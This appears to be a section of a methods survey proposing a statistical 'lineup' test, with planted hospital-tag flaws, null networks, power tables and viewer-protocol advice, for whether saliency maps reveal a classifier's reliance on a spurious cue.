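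When the lineup contains maps of other images, the task changes slightly, and viewers see one photograph and pick the map that belongs to it. This is worth testing because a map can locate the right area without containing any information about the image it is supposed to explain. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged the areas that experts had marked as pneumonia in earlier X-rays and used that average as the map for every new X-ray. It located pneumonia better than seven of the eight saliency methods they tested. But a method can pass this matching test without revealing anything about the network. An edge detector would pass easily, because its picture of a bird looks like that bird. The test also doesn't apply to feature visualizations, which have no input image.

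Arun and colleagues also used maps of different X-rays to set a passing threshold for weight randomization. A method passed if randomizing the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another X-ray did. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this test on both of their X-ray collections. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the comparison researchers choose.

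#### How much clean networks differ

Only the clean networks in the last row test whether a picture reveals a flaw. They have the same design and training procedure as the flawed network but different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights and the order of the training images. Their maps show viewers how much networks vary without the flaw.

This variation can be large. Arun and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks to detect collapsed lungs and compared the two networks' maps of the same X-rays. The average structural similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of the image. For networks trained to detect pneumonia, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.84, again with SmoothGrad lowest and XRAI highest.

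These figures help to interpret the Cause-for-Concern Measure, which compares the maps that a flawed network and a clean one produce for images without the cue. For SmoothGrad and the hospital tag, the similarity was 0.39. Arun and colleagues' two networks had no planted difference, yet their SmoothGrad maps were even less alike. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the tasks and networks differed, but a person cannot conclude from a clear difference between two maps that one of the networks is flawed.

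### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately left out a correction for testing many brain areas at once, so a standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) argues that research explaining neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

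The paper recommends applying the same method to a number of null networks, B, and computing

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 19 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. This is also the p-value when a single viewer picks the real picture from a lineup of 20, so a lineup is essentially the same test with a person's judgement in place of a computed score.

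One of the paper's experiments shows how much the comparison can matter. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Beating chance was therefore not enough to show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. According to the paper, much of the information in a similar experiment with parts of speech is already in the input words and survives the random layers. Saliency maps that trace the outline of a bird have a comparable problem, since the outline is already in the photograph.

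The paper calls the removal of such errors "a low bar", and a lineup whose null pictures come from random networks sets a low bar too. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) similarly notes that when people view plots of data, a null hypothesis that is too simple can make the real plot obvious. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so viewers can pick out its picture without learning anything about hospital tags. Partly trained networks, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests, would probably make the task harder, but they would not isolate the flaw either.

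The paper's framework concerns whether an explanation is faithful to the network, and it excludes studies of what people understand. Showing its null networks to human viewers therefore goes beyond what the paper proposes. The reasoning about null networks still applies, but the paper offers no evidence about how people would respond to them.

### Computed p-values for highlighted regions

Another line of work computes p-values for saliency maps without any viewers. The main difficulty is that the map determines which region to test. Suppose an image consists of 20 patches of random noise, and the map always highlights the brightest patch. A patch chosen in advance would look unusually bright at the 5% level one time in 20. The brightest patch would do so 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). An ordinary test ignores this selection, so its p-values are too small.

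Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for the selection with a technique called selective inference. They compare the highlighted region of a patient's brain scan with the same region of a healthy person's scan. In one version of the test, T is the difference in average brightness between the two regions, and the p-value is

p = P(|T| ≥ |T observed|, given that the map highlights the same region)

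This probability assumes there is no real difference. To compute it, the researchers vary the two scans along a line on which only T changes, and find every point where the network's map would still highlight exactly the same region. The search is feasible because the networks use operations such as taking the larger of zero and some value, so the map's values change along the line in straight segments that a program can check one by one. The researchers then calculate the p-value from the distribution of T, which is a normal distribution restricted to the points they found.

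In one example, the map highlighted a region of a scan with no tumour. The ordinary p-value rounded to 0.00, while the selective p-value was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both p-values rounded to 0.00. In simulations on pure-noise images, the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, but the ordinary test did not.

The method tests whether the highlighted part of the patient's scan differs from the healthy scan, not whether the network is flawed. If the patient's scan has a hospital tag and the healthy one does not, the p-value would be small for a network that relies on the tag, but also for a clean network whose map happens to highlight it. The test also assumes that the noise in the scans is normally distributed and that its variance is known or can be estimated from other data.

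Later papers apply selective inference to other networks. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) covers attention maps, which show how a vision transformer weights the parts of an image. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) covers networks that process graphs, and *si4onnx* (2025) describes a Python package for such tests. But researchers still need to compare against clean networks to find out whether an explanation exposes a flaw.

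### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to know whether saliency maps reveal that a network relies on a hospital tag when it estimates bone age from X-rays. They train two kinds of network on the same X-rays, with the same number of tags. For the flawed networks, they put every tag on X-rays of one class, such as "pre-puberty". For the clean networks, they scatter the tags at random across the classes, so the tags don't predict the class.

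The clean networks' training X-rays need to include tags because otherwise the two kinds of network would differ in more than their reliance on the tag. The researchers then add tags to new X-rays to check that this changes the prediction of every flawed network and of no clean one.

Each lineup contains maps from 19 clean networks and one flawed network, in random order. All 20 maps explain the same class score for the same tagged X-ray, which appears beside them. Twenty people view one lineup each, and each lineup uses a newly drawn set of maps from clean networks. Without being told about the tags, each person must pick the network whose map differs most from the others.

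#### How many correct picks are needed

As with plots of data, at least four of 20 viewers must pick correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.016). Three would not be enough, because guessing produces three or more correct picks 7.5% of the time.

If each viewer has a 25% chance of picking the flawed network, at least four will do so 77% of the time, so the test's power is 0.77. Because viewers choose among 20 pictures, a 25% success rate corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory. The same viewers would be right about 71% of the time if they judged networks one at a time and half the networks were flawed.

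| Sensitivity (d′) | Correct picks | Power with 20 viewers | Power with 40 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 20% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 70% | 97% |
| 1.1 | 25% | 77% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 98% | over 99% |

With 40 viewers, five correct picks are enough for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.048). Doubling the number of viewers helps most when the flaw is hard to see. A failure with 20 viewers would be little evidence against a weak effect, because even if nobody picked the flawed network, the true success rate could be as high as 14% (a d′ of about 0.6).

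#### One flawed network or twenty

These calculations require the viewers' picks to be independent. Giving each viewer new null pictures does not ensure this if everyone sees the same flawed network, because its map may look odd for reasons unrelated to the tag. *vinference*, a software package for planning lineup experiments, therefore distinguishes between showing each viewer different data and showing everyone the same data with different null plots.

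Suppose all viewers judge oddness in the same way and always pick the oddest map. If the flaw has no visible effect, at least four of the 20 will still pick the flawed network about 9% of the time, compared with 1.6% if their picks were independent. The researchers would need nine correct picks to keep the chance of a false positive below 5%. Real viewers agree less than this, so the right threshold is probably between four and nine.

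The researchers can avoid the problem by training 20 flawed networks and giving each viewer a different one. With new clean networks for every lineup, this takes 400 networks. That is practical for small networks, since Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 for each cue, but expensive for large ones. It also makes the result more useful, because it applies to networks that have learned to rely on the tag rather than to a single network. If the researchers can train only one flawed network, they should use a correction like the one by Vanderplas and colleagues.

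#### Drawing the maps

How an explanation is displayed could determine the test's result. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions of a map when it covered more than the object, and 2.4 when it covered less. As the match between map and object improved, acceptance rose more quickly for heat maps and contour lines than for on-off masks. In early trials, when people saw the pictures one at a time, their answers varied widely and depended on the order. This supports showing pictures together, as a lineup does.

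All 20 maps in a lineup should have the same style and colours, and the researchers should decide how to scale their brightness before collecting any data. If the flawed network has larger gradients everywhere, a common scale will make its whole map brighter, and viewers may pick it without noticing the tag. Scaling each map to its own maximum removes this clue, but it can make a faint and meaningless map look as strong as the others. The researchers could also show the same maps in another style to a separate group, to find out how much the result depends on how the maps are displayed.

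Twenty heat maps on one screen are small, and a hospital tag may take up only a few pixels, so viewers should be able to enlarge each map. The distance measure δ from *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* can help find unsuitable lineups in advance, but it should not replace the viewers.

Researchers who run this check by computer can use more than 19 null pictures. When Li and colleagues used a neural network to judge residual plots, they typically needed at least 100 null plots for a stable 5% threshold. A check with this many clean networks could reveal a difference that a single lineup misses.

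### False alarms

Some viewers should see lineups of only clean networks, to measure how often people believe they have found a flaw when there is none. The 5% chance level follows from the random order, so establishing it does not require these lineups.

To measure this, the researchers could ask each viewer, after they pick a network, whether it really works differently from the others. Suppose 80% say yes when the lineup contains a flawed network and 60% say yes when all 20 networks are clean. The d′ for this question is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Without the all-clean lineups, readers would know only that 80% of viewers had reported a difference.

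This comparison needs more viewers than analyzing the picks does. With 20 viewers per group, a difference between 80% and 60% could easily arise by chance. The researchers would need about 80 viewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Requiring everyone to pick a plot keeps the calculation simple, but some viewers will see no difference and have to guess. Li and colleagues let people select no plot, and counted this as selecting all 20. Either approach works if the researchers decide on it beforehand.

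Li and colleagues also gave each participant two lineups with an obvious answer and kept only those who got at least one right, which excluded just 11 of 454 people. For saliency maps, such a lineup could contain one network with random weights among 19 trained ones, if the saliency method responds to the weights. These lineups should come last, so that viewers don't learn from them what to look for. Nobody should see two lineups with the same flaw either, because someone who has found one hospital tag will look for others.

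### What differs, and does it matter?

Viewers of a lineup have to decide for themselves what "most different" means, and *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) points out that they may not interpret it as the researchers intended. One viewer might look for an unusual highlight and another for the blurriest map, so a correct pick doesn't show that the viewer noticed the tag.

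The researchers should therefore ask viewers to describe what looked different. Independent raters, who don't know which lineup each viewer saw, can then count the answers that mention the tag. The all-clean lineups provide a baseline for this count. All the X-rays have tags, and maps from clean networks often highlight them, so some viewers will mention the tag whichever lineup they see. If 12 of 20 viewers mention the tag when one network relies on it, and nine of 20 mention it when none does, the maps have added little.

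Suppose five of 20 viewers pick the flawed network, but only one of them mentions the tag. That result is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003), so the flaw probably affects the maps in a way people can see. But at most one of the 20 has identified the problem. The other four may have noticed only that the map was unusually speckled, which would not help an engineer work out what to fix.

At the end, the researchers could ask viewers whether they would use the network they picked in a hospital that puts no tags on its X-rays. To answer well, a viewer has to recognize that the tag is irrelevant to bone age. The researchers should report these answers separately from the picks.

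### Variations

Several other lineups can use the same networks. In one, the 20 maps would show an X-ray without a tag. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that would alert a person, but 20 viewers who didn't know the answer would test this more fairly.

Another lineup would show each network's predictions for a set of X-rays instead of the maps, like the output-only grid in the Two4Two study. If viewers found the flawed network just as often, the maps would have added nothing to what viewers could learn from the predictions. The result would depend on the choice of X-rays, because if every tagged X-ray in the set belongs to the "pre-puberty" class, the flawed network's predictions might look normal or even unusually good.

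To compare two saliency methods, the researchers could show the same networks to two groups, with a different method for each group. To compare two flaws, they could use what *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) calls a dual lineup, which contains two competing signals. For instance, the lineup might contain 18 clean networks, one that relies on a tag, and one that relies on a striped pattern. The share of viewers who pick each flawed network would show which flaw is easier to see, but not whether people would detect the less visible flaw on its own.

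The design also works for feature visualizations. Each of the 20 pictures would be a synthetic image for the class "pre-puberty", made from a different network. This requires no X-ray, so the researchers don't have to choose one that contains the cue. But one network can produce different images on different runs, so the researchers should make several for each network and show them together as one entry in the lineup. Otherwise, viewers may respond to differences between runs instead of differences between networks.

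### Limits of the design

The lineup is hard to use for auditing real models, because auditors rarely have clean versions of a model. To train clean versions, they would have to know what the cue is and remove it from the training data. They could instead retrain the model on the same data with new random seeds, but most of the new models would probably learn to rely on the tag too. No map would then stand out, and the auditors might wrongly conclude that the model was sound. A lineup built this way could reveal only flaws specific to one model, such as a coding error or deliberate tampering.

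An audit also needs viewers who have not yet seen the model's maps. *EVM* (2023) considers it impractical to require impartial observers even in ordinary data analysis, where null plots are much easier to make. The lineup is therefore mainly useful for testing explanation methods on planted flaws before anyone relies on them.

Success in a lineup may not carry over to an audit, because side-by-side comparison makes small differences easier to see and an auditor with a single map has nothing to compare it with. But a lineup may also be harder in some ways. A radiologist who sees one map that highlights a tag may object at once, because bone age has nothing to do with tags. In a lineup, several clean networks' maps may highlight the tag too, so the flawed network's map will not stand out. In that case, the radiologist's objection to a single map would be a false alarm half the time or more,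 depending on how many models are flawed, but it would look like a success in an audit of a flawed model.

The result also depends on which X-ray is used, because a lineup shows how 20 networks respond to a single image. A flaw that is invisible in this image might be obvious in another, and viewers who see only one image cannot notice that a network's maps keep highlighting the same corner. Each entry could instead show one network's maps for four X-rays, but viewers would then have 80 maps to look through. Using fewer networks would make this manageable but raise the chance of a correct guess, for example from 5% with 20 networks to 10% with ten.

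A planted tag is an easy case in some ways, because it has a fixed position and sharp edges and the researchers know that the network relies on it. Background blur would be a harder test, since no saliency method in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 tests showed it clearly. A cue that the network only partly relies on would also be harder, because real networks often combine a spurious cue with proper evidence.

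### Compared with other experiments on planted flaws

Earlier experiments with planted flaws asked people different questions, and a lineup would not replace all of them.

| Viewers' task | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Rate whether one model is fit for sale | Whether people would act on a flaw | Whether a low rating comes from the flaw or from a strict viewer |
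| Judge whether named features matter to a model | Which features people think it uses | Whether they would have thought of those features themselves |
| Choose the better of two models | Whether people can tell these two models apart | Whether they differ more than two clean models do |
| Pick the most different model in a lineup | Whether the flaw changes the pictures more than a new random seed does | Whether people understand the flaw or would reject the model |

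The caption experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* illustrates the second row. Its workers did barely better than guessing, even though the researchers had named both cues. But the task required them to interpret the maps, which a lineup does not. Some workers might have seen that the two networks' maps differed without knowing what the difference meant. A lineup with the same kinds of network could test this. If viewers could pick out the network that relied on captions, the difficulty would lie in interpreting the maps. If they could not, the maps would probably lack a visible trace of that reliance.

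A lineup improves on a choice between two models mainly because the 19 clean networks show the normal range of variation. When Im and colleagues asked people to compare two vehicle detectors, any difference between the maps could have come from the planted flaw or from chance differences in training. A lineup also improves on ratings because everyone has to pick one network, so a reluctance to criticize models cannot lower the score. However, a rating experiment comes closer to the decision an auditor has to make, which a lineup with follow-up questions only roughly covers.

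Running the lineup before a rating experiment would be sensible because the lineup needs only 20 to 40 viewers. If those viewers cannot find the flawed network, laypeople who see its maps alone are unlikely to reject it for the right reason. If they can, a rating experiment with both clean and flawed networks would show whether people still notice the flaw when they have nothing to compare it with.
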